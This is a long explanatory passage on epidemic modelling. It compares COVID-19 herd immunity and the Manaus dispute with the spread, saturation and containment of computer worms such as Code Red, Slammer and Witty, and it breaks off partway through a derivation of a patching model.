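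The CDC's projection described what would happen if nothing changed, so the much lower total does not prove it wrong. Meltzer and colleagues also calculated that the epidemic would be nearly over by the same date in January if about 70 per cent of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they infected few people. Each month's delay in starting this would roughly triple the peak number of daily new cases.

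The pool of hosts limited the epidemic to about 300 times the number of people actually infected. Doubling the population, with the same number of contacts per person, would have made little difference to the total, but another month's delay could have changed it substantially.

### One curve, two causes

Case counts alone would not have shown how different Salvador and Liberia were, because in the SIR equations they depend only on the product of β, the rate of contact, and s, the susceptible share. People lower β when they avoid each other, while depletion lowers s.

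In the example of 1,000 hosts, caution and depletion can lower R to the same value. After round 6, 886 hosts are still susceptible. If every infected host then made one contact instead of two, R would drop to about 0.9, meaning that 100 cases would lead to about 90 new ones. If behaviour doesn't change, depletion brings R to the same value in round 10, when 507 susceptible hosts remain. If the cautious hosts went back to two contacts after one round, R would jump to about 1.6 and their outbreak would grow again. The depleted outbreak would not rebound this way, because its hosts never reduced their contacts.

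Doctors have long misread such curves. Kuperman recounts that in 1918 they credited a vaccine with the fall in influenza deaths in US cities, although the vaccine contained killed bacteria and could not protect against a virus. He sees the fall as the normal course of an epidemic without immunization, but the curve doesn't establish that either. San Francisco, one of the two cities whose deaths he plots, had closed its schools and theatres and ordered people to wear masks. Influenza returned that winter after the city lifted these rules.

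Blood surveys separate the two causes most directly because they estimate s, and they are most convincing when older samples exist for comparison. Contact surveys and location data from mobile phones can show whether β fell. If cases rebound in towns that largely escaped the first wave but not in hard-hit towns under the same rules, immunity is the likely reason. The end of restrictions is another test, because a population with few susceptible people left should then see only small outbreaks, provided that immunity lasts and the virus does not change.

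### Why unequal contacts make an outbreak smaller

In the simple models, every host is equally likely to catch and pass on the infection. Suppose instead that half of the hosts make and receive three times as many contacts as the other half. If R0 is still 2, the final size equation, worked out for each half separately, gives the following results.

| | Infected when R falls to 1 | Final size |
|---|---|---|
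| All hosts alike | 50% | 80% |
| Unequal hosts, both halves together | 38% | 63% |
| Sociable half only | 53% | 83% |
| Less sociable half only | 22% | 44% |

Hosts with many contacts tend to catch the infection early, and they would also have passed it to the most others. Once they have had it, R falls faster than the number of susceptible hosts does. When the outbreak starts to shrink, 62 per cent of hosts are still susceptible, but most of them have few contacts.

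This comparison keeps R0 the same. If hosts still average two contacts each, the unequal spread of contacts raises R0 to 2.5, because the infection reaches the most sociable hosts first. The outbreak then grows faster at the start but still infects only 74 per cent of hosts instead of 80. Differences in susceptibility also reduce the final size, because the most susceptible hosts are infected first. Differences in infectiousness alone do not, because the most infectious hosts are no more likely than others to be infected early.

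Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) applied this reasoning to COVID-19 in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity to SARS-CoV-2*. The herd immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune to keep R below 1 without restrictions. With an R0 of 2.5 and identical people, it is 60 per cent. Britton and colleagues divided the population into six age groups with realistic patterns of contact, and made a quarter of people twice as socially active as normal and another quarter half as active. If immunity came from infection, the threshold fell to 43 per cent. Activity mattered more than age, since differences in activity alone lowered the threshold to 46 per cent. Britton and colleagues offered the 43 per cent as an illustration, because nobody had measured how much activity really varies.

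Gomes and colleagues went much further in a preprint of 2020, *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2 lowers the herd immunity threshold*. They measured variation by its coefficient, v, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, in which a few people are far above the average, the threshold is:

1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + v²))

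For an R0 of 2.5, this gives a threshold of 60 per cent when v is 0, 37 per cent when v is 1 and 17 per cent when v is 2. In a related study, several of the same researchers fitted models to the first waves in Belgium, England, Portugal and Spain and estimated thresholds of 10 to 20 per cent.

They inferred the amount of variation largely from how quickly the curves had bent. But the curves had bent during lockdowns, so the models had to estimate how much of the bend came from reduced contact and how much from selective depletion, which look much the same in case counts. All four countries had large new waves in the autumn and winter of 2020. *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic, not herd immunity* (Tkachenko et al., 2021) identified another difficulty, which is that people who see many others one month may see few the next. A first wave removes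 those who are sociable at the time, but others later become sociable, and R rises again.

### The dispute over Manaus

Manaus, a city of about two million in the Brazilian Amazon, had one of the world's worst first waves of COVID-19. Deaths peaked in the spring of 2020 and then fell for months, although people took few precautions. *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon during a largely unmitigated epidemic* (Buss et al., 2021) reports that 44 per cent of blood donors tested in June 2020 had detectable antibodies. The share fell in later months because antibodies fade. After correction for this and for infections that the test missed, the paper estimated that 76 per cent of the population had been infected by October.

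If that was right, the wave ended because too few people were left to infect, and variation between people had not kept it small. In the model used by Gomes and colleagues, an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 and a v of 2 ends after infecting about 29 per cent of the population. The donors had passed that level by June, even before any correction.

A second wave began in December. Sabino and colleagues (2021) counted 552 COVID-19 hospital admissions from 1 to 19 December and 3,431 from 1 to 19 January, when the city's hospitals ran out of oxygen. They suggested that the first estimate might have been too high, that immunity might have faded, or that a new variant might spread more easily or evade immunity.

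Blood donors are healthy adults who volunteer, and they may have been more exposed than other residents. The correction for fading antibodies also accounts for much of the 76 per cent. When He and colleagues instead fitted a model to the city's deaths, they estimated that only about 34 per cent of residents had been infected by October. If that is right, caution must have ended the first wave. Prete and colleagues (2022), whose team overlapped with that of Buss, repeated the donor analysis in eight Brazilian cities with a different correction and again estimated about 75 per cent for Manaus. Their study also relied on donors, so it shared the main weakness of the earlier one.

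The new variant, Gamma, appeared in the city in about November 2020. Faria and colleagues (2021) estimated that it was 1.7 to 2.4 times as transmissible as earlier versions, and that past infection gave only 54 to 79 per cent as much protection against it as against them. Such a variant could cause a second wave even if Buss and colleagues were right, so we cannot tell from the second wave how many people the first one infected. With 76 per cent immune and an R0 of 2.5, R for the original virus would be 0.6. If Gamma doubled R0 to 5 and past infection prevented two-thirds of reinfections, R would be about 2.5.

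In another study, Prete and colleagues used repeated samples from the same donors to estimate how many Gamma infections were reinfections, looking for antibody levels that had fallen and then risen again. Depending on how strictly they defined a reinfection, 14 to 39 per cent of presumed Gamma infections were in people who had already had COVID-19. Most infections in the second wave, at least among donors, were therefore in people who had not been infected in the first. This fits easily with a low estimate of the first wave, but it is also possible with a high one, because half a million residents would still have been uninfected.

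### How the pool refills

Depletion protects a population only until new susceptible hosts appear. Births supply them slowly. *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* reports that, before vaccination, measles needed a population of 300,000 to 500,000 to persist, which is why it died out on the Faroes but kept returning in waves in London. The review *Chikungunya* reports that outbreaks of that disease stopped or shrank after infecting more than 60 per cent of some populations, and that India then went 32 years without another large one. Fading immunity can supply hosts much faster, by making recovered people susceptible again. Roell and colleagues note that Zika antibodies decline over time, though it is unclear how many people become susceptible again. A new variant can have the same effect almost at once if existing immunity does not recognise it well. *Possible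 Emergence of Zika Virus of African Lineage in Brazil* raises this concern about a second branch of the Zika virus, and it happened with the Omicron variant of COVID-19. In the United States, where most people had already been vaccinated or infected, the share with antibodies from infection rose from 34 per cent in December 2021 to 58 per cent in February 2022.

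## 1988 to 2001: the first computer worms and the saturation of Code Red

Nobody had counted the vulnerable machines when the first large computer worms arrived, although they should be easier to count than the people susceptible to a disease. A machine either has the flaw the worm uses or it doesn't, and researchers can often test for it remotely. Even for Code Red, which researchers studied closely, estimates of how many machines were vulnerable differ too much to tell how close the worm came to running out of hosts.

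### Worms and viruses before Code Red

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris released a worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. Spafford (1989) reports in *The Internet Worm* that it infected thousands of machines. It could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers with a Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. It broke into them by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using lists of other computers whose users could log in without a password.

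In the simple models, contacting an infected host again has no effect. The Morris worm had a check to stop it from running twice on one machine, but Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, show that the check often failed. Copies piled up until some machines could do no other work, so the harm could keep growing on machines already infected. The overload also alerted people to the worm. Programmers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures within 12 hours of its discovery, and repairs for all the flaws followed that evening. Some sites had shut down their mail systems in alarm, which delayed important messages by up to 20 hours. Defenders stopped this outbreak, and without a count of the vulnerable machines we can't tell how much the depletion of hosts had slowed it.

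Computer viruses, unlike worms, need some human action to spread, such as passing on an infected disk. Kephart and White, two researchers at IBM, published an epidemic model of them in 1991. In this SIS model, a cleaned computer could catch the virus again, and each computer was connected to only a few others. Their 1993 study, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, analysed virus incidents in a large group of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had caused incidents, partly because many had an R0 below 1. Viruses also spread more slowly than exponential growth would predict. Kephart and White attributed this to people exchanging software within small circles, where a virus soon reaches computers that already have it.

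### Code Red in July 2001

Code Red could contact any computer on the internet directly. It used a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye made the flaw public on 18 June 2001, Microsoft released a patch on 26 June, and the first version of the worm appeared on 12 July.

That version spread slowly because of a programming mistake. Each copy generated a list of random addresses to attack, but every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so they all produced the same list. New copies mostly contacted machines that earlier copies had already infected or failed to infect. The second version, which began spreading at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, used the same flaw but gave each copy its own list, so it could reach far more of the vulnerable machines. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) counted 359,104 infected hosts by midnight in *Code-Red*, and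 at the peak the worm infected more than 2,000 new hosts a minute.

The pool of vulnerable hosts was still much smaller than the number of web servers running Microsoft's software. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) cites a survey that found about 6 million such servers at the end of June 2001. Code Red could infect only those that ran Windows 2000, lacked the patch and were reachable from outside. The number of infected hosts was about 6 per cent of the survey total.

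Moore, Shannon and Brown worked at CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego. They could count infections worldwide because they monitored a block of one in every 256 internet addresses, almost none of which belonged to a real computer. A computer that probed an unused address there, by trying to open a web connection to it, was probably infected. At the observed rate of about 11 probes a second, an infected computer would hit the block about every 23 seconds. They counted a computer only after detecting at least two probes from it. They also used data from two smaller networks in Berkeley.

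The count of infected machines has errors in both directions. At 16:30 UTC a campus filter cut off the main monitor, leaving only a sampled record of the traffic. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) describes the total as a lower bound because it is based on only a sample of the worm's probes. Several infected machines can also share one public address, so some are not counted. But a home computer that reconnects may get a new address and be counted twice, and this error grows with time.

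### How random scanning leads to a logistic curve

Internet addresses of the type in use in 2001 are 32-digit binary numbers, so there are 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion. If N hosts are vulnerable, a scan of one random address has a chance of N/2^32 of finding one. For 360,000 hosts, that is 1 in 11,930. The number of vulnerable hosts that one infected host finds per hour, early in the outbreak, is therefore:

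K = 3,600 × scans per second × N / 2^32

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi) uses a rate of 6 scans a second for Code Red. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts, this gives a K of 1.8.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, build the rest of the model from K. Let a be the share of the pool that the worm has infected, so that Na hosts are scanning. Each finds K vulnerable hosts an hour, but only a share 1 − a of these are still uninfected. In a short time dt, the number of infected hosts rises by:

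N da = Na × K(1 − a) dt

Dividing by N and dt gives:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

This is the SI model, with K in place of β. According to this equation, the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts, a/(1 − a), grows exponentially at the rate K throughout the outbreak. If T is the time at which the worm has infected half the pool, the ratio is 1 at T, and:

a/(1 − a) = exp(K(t − T))

Solving for a gives the S-shaped logistic curve:

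a = exp(K(t − T)) / (1 + exp(K(t − T)))

Staniford and colleagues fitted this curve to the hourly number of probes at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and estimated a K of 1.8 and a halfway point of 16:54 UTC. A rough check gives similar figures. If one host out of 360,000 was infected at 10:00, a K of 1.8 puts the halfway point at about 17:06. New infections should then peak at NK/4 an hour, or 2,700 a minute, somewhat above the 2,000 that CAIDA observed before it lost its main monitor.

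The scan rate is less certain. If each infected host scanned 11 different addresses a second, a K of 1.8 would mean a pool of only 195,000, fewer than the worm infected. The 11 probes probably included repeats, because a computer that gets no reply usually tries the same address again. Zou and colleagues report that Code Red ran 99 scans in parallel and waited up to 21 seconds for each reply. If no address replied, each host would scan only 4.7 addresses a second, and the pool would be about 456,000.

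### A larger pool also means faster spread

In the earlier example of 1,000 hosts, each infected host made two contacts per round regardless of the number of hosts. A random scanner finds more vulnerable hosts per hour when there are more of them. The table assumes 6 scans a second and one infected host at the start.

| Vulnerable hosts | K (per hour) | Doubling time | Time to infect half the pool |
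|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 0.18 | 3.8 hours | 58 hours |
| 144,000 | 0.72 | 57 minutes | 16 hours |
| 360,000 | 1.8 | 23 minutes | 7 hours |
| 3,600,000 | 18 | 2.3 minutes | 50 minutes |

A larger pool of vulnerable machines gives a worm more hosts to infect and shortens the time it takes to infect them. Staniford and colleagues write that this time depends only on K, "and not at all on the number of machines", but that is true only if K stays the same, and they point out later in the paper that K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. If ten times as many machines have the flaw, the worm can infect ten times as many, and their owners have about a ninth of the time to patch them.

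### Was the doubling time 37 minutes?

Accounts of Code Red often give its doubling time as 37 minutes, especially when comparing it with Slammer, a much faster worm from 2003. Moore, Shannon and Brown used a K of 1.6 in their own fit, and the figure seems to come from dividing 60 minutes by that value, which gives 37.5.

One infected host takes an average of 37.5 minutes to infect one other. The number of infected hosts doubles sooner than that, because each new copy of Code Red started scanning at once and added its own infections. Continuous growth multiplies the number by about 2.7 in 37.5 minutes and doubles it in ln 2/K hours, or 26 minutes. With a K of 1.8, the doubling time is 23 minutes.

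Someone who estimated the pool from the growth rate, and took 37 minutes as a true doubling time, would get estimates of both K and the pool that were about 30 per cent too small.

### Estimating the pool from the growth rate

The worm's code made it stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the 1st. It stayed active on computers whose clocks were wrong, and these set off a new outbreak on 1 August. That evening Staniford posted an analysis to a security mailing list, which Williams (2001) quotes in *RE: CRv2 August 1st dynamics*. The same curve fitted the new outbreak, but K had fallen from about 1.8 to 0.7, or 39 per cent of its July value. The worm's code and the number of internet addresses had not changed, so Staniford concluded that a little less than half as many hosts were vulnerable as in July. He had estimated K before growth began to slow, so he could predict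 roughly when the worm would saturate its pool of vulnerable hosts and how many it would infect compared with July.

Roessler (2001), in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, explains why this works. Observers can estimate K from the probes that reach one small network, without knowing the size of the pool. They need the scan rate to turn K into a number of hosts, but it cancels out when they compare two outbreaks of the same worm. Using a K of 1.6 for July, Roessler calculated that the July pool was 2.3 times as large as the August pool.

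The comparison still assumes that the average infected host scanned as fast in August as in July. If owners of well-connected servers had patched first, the remaining hosts would have been slower, and the fall in K would exaggerate how much the pool had shrunk.

Other evidence leads to different estimates. CAIDA saw about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, 77 per cent of the July total. That count covered a full day instead of 14 hours, so it probably counted more computers more than once as their addresses changed. Between 2 and 16 August, CAIDA saw about 2 million infected addresses but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. The worm infected 29,710 new hosts in its busiest hour on 1 August. If that hour was the peak of a logistic curve with a K of 0.7, the pool held about 170,000 hosts, just under half of 360,000.

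CAIDA also tested a random 10,000 of the July addresses every day from 24 July. Before the August outbreak, about 32 per cent of the servers that replied had the patch. But many addresses did not reply, in some cases probably because the owner had switched off the web server or the internet provider had blocked it. The worm could no longer infect those hosts either, so the survey doesn't rule out Staniford's estimate. The patched share rose to 64 per cent only after the worm returned. By 14 August it was 60 per cent in the United States and 13 per cent in China.

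### Did Code Red burn out?

In the logistic model with a K of 1.8, Code Red had infected 98 per cent of vulnerable hosts by 19:00 UTC on 19 July, and only about one in the world was still uninfected at midnight. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had nearly saturated the vulnerable hosts before it turned itself off.

The worm's own code, rather than saturation, ended the outbreak. At midnight it switched the copies from spreading to flooding the White House website with traffic. That attack failed because it targeted a fixed numerical address, which made it easy to sidestep. Moore and Shannon write that growth was already slowing, but that the worm would have infected more hosts if it had kept spreading.

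Infection with Code Red did not make a computer immune. The worm existed only in working memory, so restarting the machine removed it but left the flaw that had let it in. CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms* reports that the worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. Unlike people who have recovered from measles, many of Code Red's hosts could be infected again after a restart, and the worm could return within two weeks.

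The data from the evening of 19 July also conflict with pure saturation. In an SI model, infected hosts keep scanning, so the number of probes should rise and then level off. Instead, it fell from about 20:00 UTC until midnight. Zou and colleagues point out that more than 150,000 of the infected hosts had stopped scanning before the worm was programmed to stop.

### The two-factor model

Zou and colleagues attribute this decline to human countermeasures and network congestion. People cleaned infected machines, patched vulnerable ones and blocked the worm's traffic. The scans also overloaded some routers, the devices that direct internet traffic, and this may have slowed the worm.

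The two-factor model keeps s, i and r from the SIR equations and adds q, the share of hosts that people protect before the worm reaches them:

ds/dt = −βsi − μs(i + r)

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

dq/dt = μs(i + r)

β = β₀(1 − i)³

The term with μ (mu) represents awareness. The more hosts the worm has infected so far, the faster people protect the rest. The last equation represents congestion. When 30 per cent of hosts are infected at once, each infected host spreads the worm at about a third of the original rate.

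Zou and colleagues chose values of 0.8 for β₀, 0.05 for γ and 0.06 for μ, measured per time step. With these values, the model reproduces the evening decline in active hosts. In their model, the worm had infected only about 60 per cent of vulnerable machines by 19:00 UTC, compared with 98 per cent in the logistic model.

With these values R0 is 16, and in the ordinary SIR equations the worm would infect practically every host. In the model without the midnight stop, congestion alone saves almost no hosts, and patching uninfected machines at the assumed rate, without congestion, saves about 8 per cent. With both factors, people protect roughly a quarter of the hosts before the worm arrives, because congestion gives them more time to patch.

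The model fits better than the logistic curve, but it has more adjustable parameters, and Zou and colleagues chose the values to match the data. They had reports of routers crashing and restarting but no direct measurement of how much the worm's scanning slowed. Probes may also have declined in the evening partly because people turned off infected computers for the night. Moore, Shannon and Brown found that in August the number of active infected hosts rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell as people switched off their office computers. About 44 per cent of the hosts infected in July were in the United States, where the working day was ending as probes declined.

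The early growth of the outbreak is not enough to determine how large the pool of vulnerable hosts was. In *Fitting a Code-Red Virus Spread Model*, Kolesnichenko, Haverkort and colleagues fitted a model to CAIDA's data up to about 16:20 UTC, trying pools between 500,000 and 6 million hosts. Pools of up to 2 million fitted best, but the researchers did not claim to have found the correct parameters. At this stage, a large pool with a low infection rate per host produces nearly the same curve as a small pool with a high one. The later slowdown would help distinguish them if running out of hosts were its only cause, but patching, congestion and the end of the working day also slow the spread, as lockdowns did with COVID-19.

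If the pool held 360,000 hosts, Code Red infected nearly all of them in July. If it held 456,000, the estimate from the slower scan rate, the worm infected about 79 per cent. Depletion was substantial in either case. If the pool held 2 million, the worm infected only 18 per cent, and depletion would explain little of the slowdown.

### Other worms use the same hosts

On 4 August an unrelated worm, Code Red II, began to exploit the same flaw. Staniford and colleagues report that competition from it held back the original Code Red for a while. Code Red II stopped by design on 1 October, but the original kept returning every month and grew stronger each time. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that new machines were replenishing the supply of vulnerable hosts, since a standard installation of Windows 2000 Server included the vulnerable web software.

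Code Red II chose a completely random address only one time in eight and otherwise scanned its own part of the internet, where computers were more likely to run the same software. The formula for K doesn't apply to such a worm, because the chance of finding a host depends on how many are nearby. Code Red II could also spread quickly through a company's internal network once it had passed the firewall.

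Another worm, Nimda, followed on 18 September. It had at least five ways of spreading, including email, shared folders and the back doors that Code Red II had left on infected computers. Infection by one worm could therefore make a computer easier for another to enter.

Code Red's requests also crashed or restarted some printers, routers and modems with web interfaces, even though the worm could not infect them.

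### When the pool is too small for an outbreak

A random scanner that never stops will eventually find every vulnerable host. If each infected host can make only a limited number of scans, R0 is that number multiplied by N/2^32, where N is the number of vulnerable hosts. When N is 360,000, R0 is below 1 if the limit is less than 11,930 scans.

Sellke and colleagues at Purdue University proposed a defence based on this threshold. A network would count how many different addresses each computer contacted over several weeks, then disconnect and check any computer that reached a fixed limit. With a limit of 10,000, Code Red's R0 would have been 10,000 × 360,000/2^32, or 0.84. Starting from ten infected hosts, the worm would have infected about 60 in total on average, with a 99 per cent chance of infecting fewer than 360. At 6 scans a second, a host would reach the limit in 28 minutes. A slower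 worm would take longer but infect no more hosts, because the limit applies to the number of scans, not their rate.

Such a limit would rarely disturb ordinary users. Of 1,645 computers Sellke and colleagues examined at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 97 per cent contacted fewer than 100 different addresses in 30 days, and the most active contacted about 4,000. The defence works best if every network adopts it, and it assumes that the worm scans evenly, which Code Red II did not do.

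Whether a scan limit can contain a worm also depends on the number of vulnerable hosts. Sellke and colleagues estimated this from the number of infected hosts, which they noted was a lower bound. A limit of 10,000 scans per infected host keeps R0 below 1 only if there are fewer than about 430,000 vulnerable hosts. With 456,000, R0 would be 1.06, and a large outbreak would be possible. With 2 million, R0 would be 4.7, enough to infect about 99 per cent of them. A limit of 5,000 scans would keep R0 below 1 for up to about 859,000 vulnerable hosts.

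Owners can also keep R0 below 1 by cleaning and patching infected machines, and they have more time to do so when fewer hosts are vulnerable. If each infected machine makes 6 scans a second and 360,000 hosts are vulnerable, it takes an average of 33 minutes to infect another, so owners would have to clean and patch each machine within that time on average. With 3,600 vulnerable hosts, they would have 55 hours.

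## 2003 to 2004: Slammer, Witty and what speed can change

A machine infected with Code Red took about half an hour to infect another. In January 2003 a new worm, SQL Slammer, took less than nine seconds, yet it infected only about a fifth as many machines as Code Red.

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 and its desktop version. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, in July 2002. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

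Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies from the addresses it tried. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, about a tenth the size of Code Red. It used UDP, a protocol that sends data without setting up a connection, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its internet link allowed. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues calculate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* that a machine could make about 280 scans a second on a link of 1 megabit per second and 28,000 on one of 100 megabits, compared with about 6 for Code Red. The fastest infected machine they observed made 26,000 scans a second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

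At that stage each infected host infected about seven others a minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the first analysis of the outbreak by Moore, Paxson and colleagues. They give a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, and the 37 minutes usually quoted for Code Red is about 260 times as long. Like the Code Red figure, the 8.5 seconds seems to be the time one host takes to infect another, so the true doubling time would be about 6 seconds.

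### Bandwidth ran short before hosts did

For about 40 seconds, Slammer followed the same logistic curve as Code Red. If it had stayed on that curve, it would have spread from one host to 90 per cent of the pool in about two minutes. Its growth slowed early because it ran short of bandwidth, the amount of data a network can carry per second.

Slammer's total scan rate levelled off at about 55 million a second after three minutes. At the early average of 4,000 scans a second per host, fewer than 14,000 hosts could have produced that many, and 75,000 would have produced 300 million. Infected machines at the same site often shared one internet link, and once a few copies had filled it, further infections there added almost no scans. *Inside the Slammer Worm* also mentions networks that shut down under the load. The epidemic model in *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and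 bandwidth-saturating internet worms* includes a bandwidth limit and fits the total scan rate well.

The worm then began to run short of new hosts. At a fixed total of 55 million random scans a second, each internet address is scanned every 78 seconds on average, and 90 per cent of addresses are scanned at least once within three minutes. Moore and colleagues estimate that the worm would take a little over ten minutes to cover 90 per cent of the internet at this rate, but they don't show the calculation.

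Congestion may have given defenders against Code Red useful time, but with Slammer it gave them only a few extra minutes, late on a Friday night in the United States. "Basically within one minute, the game was over," Johannes Ullrich, who ran a network of monitoring computers, told CBS News in *Internet Worm Keeps Striking*. Many sites began blocking the worm's packets within an hour, but Weaver and colleagues date the first substantial response to two or three hours after the start. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where *Lab Quickly Clamps Down on Slammer Worm* (2003) praised an engineer's quick thinking, containment still took up to two hours. The blocking relieved the networks but came too late to prevent many infections.

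### How many machines were vulnerable

The 90 per cent figure comes from the scan rate, since nobody had counted the vulnerable machines. Infected machines were also hard to count, because mistakes in Slammer's random number generator confined each copy to a limited set of addresses, and many copies never contacted the networks where researchers were monitoring traffic. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes and describe this as a lower bound. The security company F-Secure put the number at up to 200,000, according to Datamation's *Internet Recovering from Slammer Attack*.

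The method that Staniford used for Code Red gives another estimate of the number of vulnerable machines. If each infected host made 4,000 scans a second and infected seven others a minute, about 125,000 machines were vulnerable. If 8.5 seconds really was a doubling time, the number was about 88,000. Microsoft had sold a million copies of SQL Server 2000, so most copies were probably patched, behind a firewall or not connected to the internet.

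The case that Slammer ran out of hosts is nonetheless stronger than the case that Code Red did. Slammer had no built-in stopping date, and people had barely begun to defend against it. At 55 million scans a second, every address would receive about 46 scans in an hour. Almost no vulnerable machine could have escaped that many unless a filter or a clogged link blocked them.

### Harm to machines that were never infected

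Slammer carried no payload and did not delete or alter files. Most of the harm came from the packets that infected machines sent. These packets filled the links the machines shared with other computers and crashed some of the equipment that directs network traffic.

In APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), a former network operator at DePaul University in Chicago recalls that a handful of infected machines filled the university's connection and left it almost unusable. Near Seattle, dispatchers for two police departments and at least 14 fire departments worked with pencil and paper for hours. Bank of America customers could not withdraw cash from most of the bank's 13,000 ATMs. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that Continental Airlines cancelled and delayed flights after its ticketing and check-in systems failed, and that South Korean internet providers suspended service. New Scientist's *Slammer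 worm chokes the internet* quotes South Korea's communications minister describing a "total internet breakdown".

The worm also entered the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003) describes how it got in. The owner's firewall blocked the kind of packet that Slammer used, but a consultant had a separate line into the company's network that bypassed the firewall. The plant's computer engineers did not know that a patch existed. By 4:50 in the afternoon, some 16 hours after the worm's release, traffic had made a display of safety information unavailable, and the display stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. Another plant computer was down for more than six hours, but the systems that control and protect the reactor kept working.

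Speed increased the damage here without adding hosts. At Code Red's rate of 6 scans a second, 75,000 infected machines would have sent 450,000 packets a second instead of 55 million, and far fewer networks would have failed. The number of infected hosts is a poor measure of the damage from a worm that floods networks, because the damage also depends on how much traffic each host sends and who shares its connection.

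This harm was brief. The congestion had almost cleared by Monday, and restarting a machine removed the worm, as it had with Code Red. The former DePaul operator monitored about 300 systems around the internet for several weeks in early 2023 and received no Slammer packets. Moore and colleagues worried more about a worm that would spread for ten minutes and then go quiet, because investigators might need hours or days just to notice the attack.

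### Witty and the danger to small pools

A worm that scans faster can make up for having fewer vulnerable machines to infect. Before Slammer, a program installed on fewer than about 20,000 connected machines seemed a poor target, because random scans would rarely find one of them. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect 20,000 hosts in under an hour. The Witty worm, released 14 months after Slammer, infected a still smaller population in about that time.

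Witty exploited a flaw in firewall software from Internet Security Systems. It appeared on the evening of 19 March 2004, one day after the company had announced the flaw and released corrected versions. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that it infected at most 12,000 hosts and reached most of the vulnerable ones within 45 minutes. The owners of these machines had all installed security software and, unlike many of Slammer's victims, had not neglected a patch for months.

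At the height of the outbreak, the average host infected by Witty sent 970 packets a second, which in a pool of 12,000 hosts gives 9.8 infections per host per hour in the early stage. Witty had infected 110 hosts after ten seconds and 160 after 30 seconds. Shannon and Moore conclude that its author had prepared a list of targets or already controlled some vulnerable machines. Starting from 160 hosts, the logistic curve reaches 90 per cent of the pool in about 40 minutes, close to what they observed. Starting from one host would have taken about half an hour longer. At Code Red's 6 scans a second, also starting from one host, infecting even half the pool would have taken six and a half days.

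Unlike Slammer, Witty destroyed data. After every 20,000 packets it overwrote a randomly chosen part of the hard disk, until the machine crashed or somebody restarted it. eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* reported an analysis predicting that the worm would eventually die out along with the machines it infected. Half the infected hosts were inactive after 12 hours, and Shannon and Moore think crashes were the main reason, though filtering and repairs also contributed.

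Each round of Witty's damage affected only a small part of the disk, so most infected machines kept working long enough to pass the worm on. About one random packet in 358,000 would reach a vulnerable machine, so a host had to survive an average of 18 rounds to infect one other, even when all the rest were still susceptible. If the first round had crashed every machine, R0 would have fallen to about 0.06 and the outbreak would have ended almost at once.

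The count of 12,000 may be too low. In *Witty once more*, a post on F-Secure's blog, Mikko (2004) points out that some machines crashed before observers could detect them and that others sat behind a second firewall that may have blocked their scans. An early version of CAIDA's analysis (2004) also describes a small supply of new hosts, hundreds of vulnerable computers that came online on Saturday morning when their owners switched them on. A worm that had stopped scanning after its first hour would have missed them.

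### Half a second for a million hosts

A worm that scans at random wastes nearly all its packets on addresses it can't infect. A flash worm would avoid this by carrying a list of vulnerable addresses its author had collected in advance. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) used measured delays between internet hosts to simulate a flash worm that, like Slammer, spreads in single packets. It infected 95 per cent of a million hosts in 510 milliseconds and 99 per cent in 1.2 seconds. Two years earlier, three of the same researchers had estimated that a flash worm would take up to 30 seconds.

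Nobody had reported a flash worm in the wild when they wrote. In *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, Nicol (2006) notes that the result assumes a very well-connected starting machine. He found that, under the same assumptions, a worm could spread nearly twice as fast by sending its packets in a better order.

A flash worm can infect only the machines on its list. Lists go out of date, so some vulnerable machines would be missing, and wrong entries could leave whole branches of the outbreak with no host to start them. A flash worm may therefore reach a smaller share of vulnerable machines than a random scanner, which is much slower but can eventually find machines that its author never knew about.

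### A race between infection and patching

In the simple models, a worm's speed does not affect the final size of the outbreak, but it does when defenders patch susceptible hosts while the worm is spreading.

Let s be the share of the original pool that is still susceptible and i the share that is infected. The worm spreads at rate b, which is the K of the Code Red model, and defenders patch each susceptible host at rate m. Infected hosts stay infected. The equations are:

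ds/dt = −bsi − ms

di/dt = bsi

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

ds/di = −1 − m/(bi)

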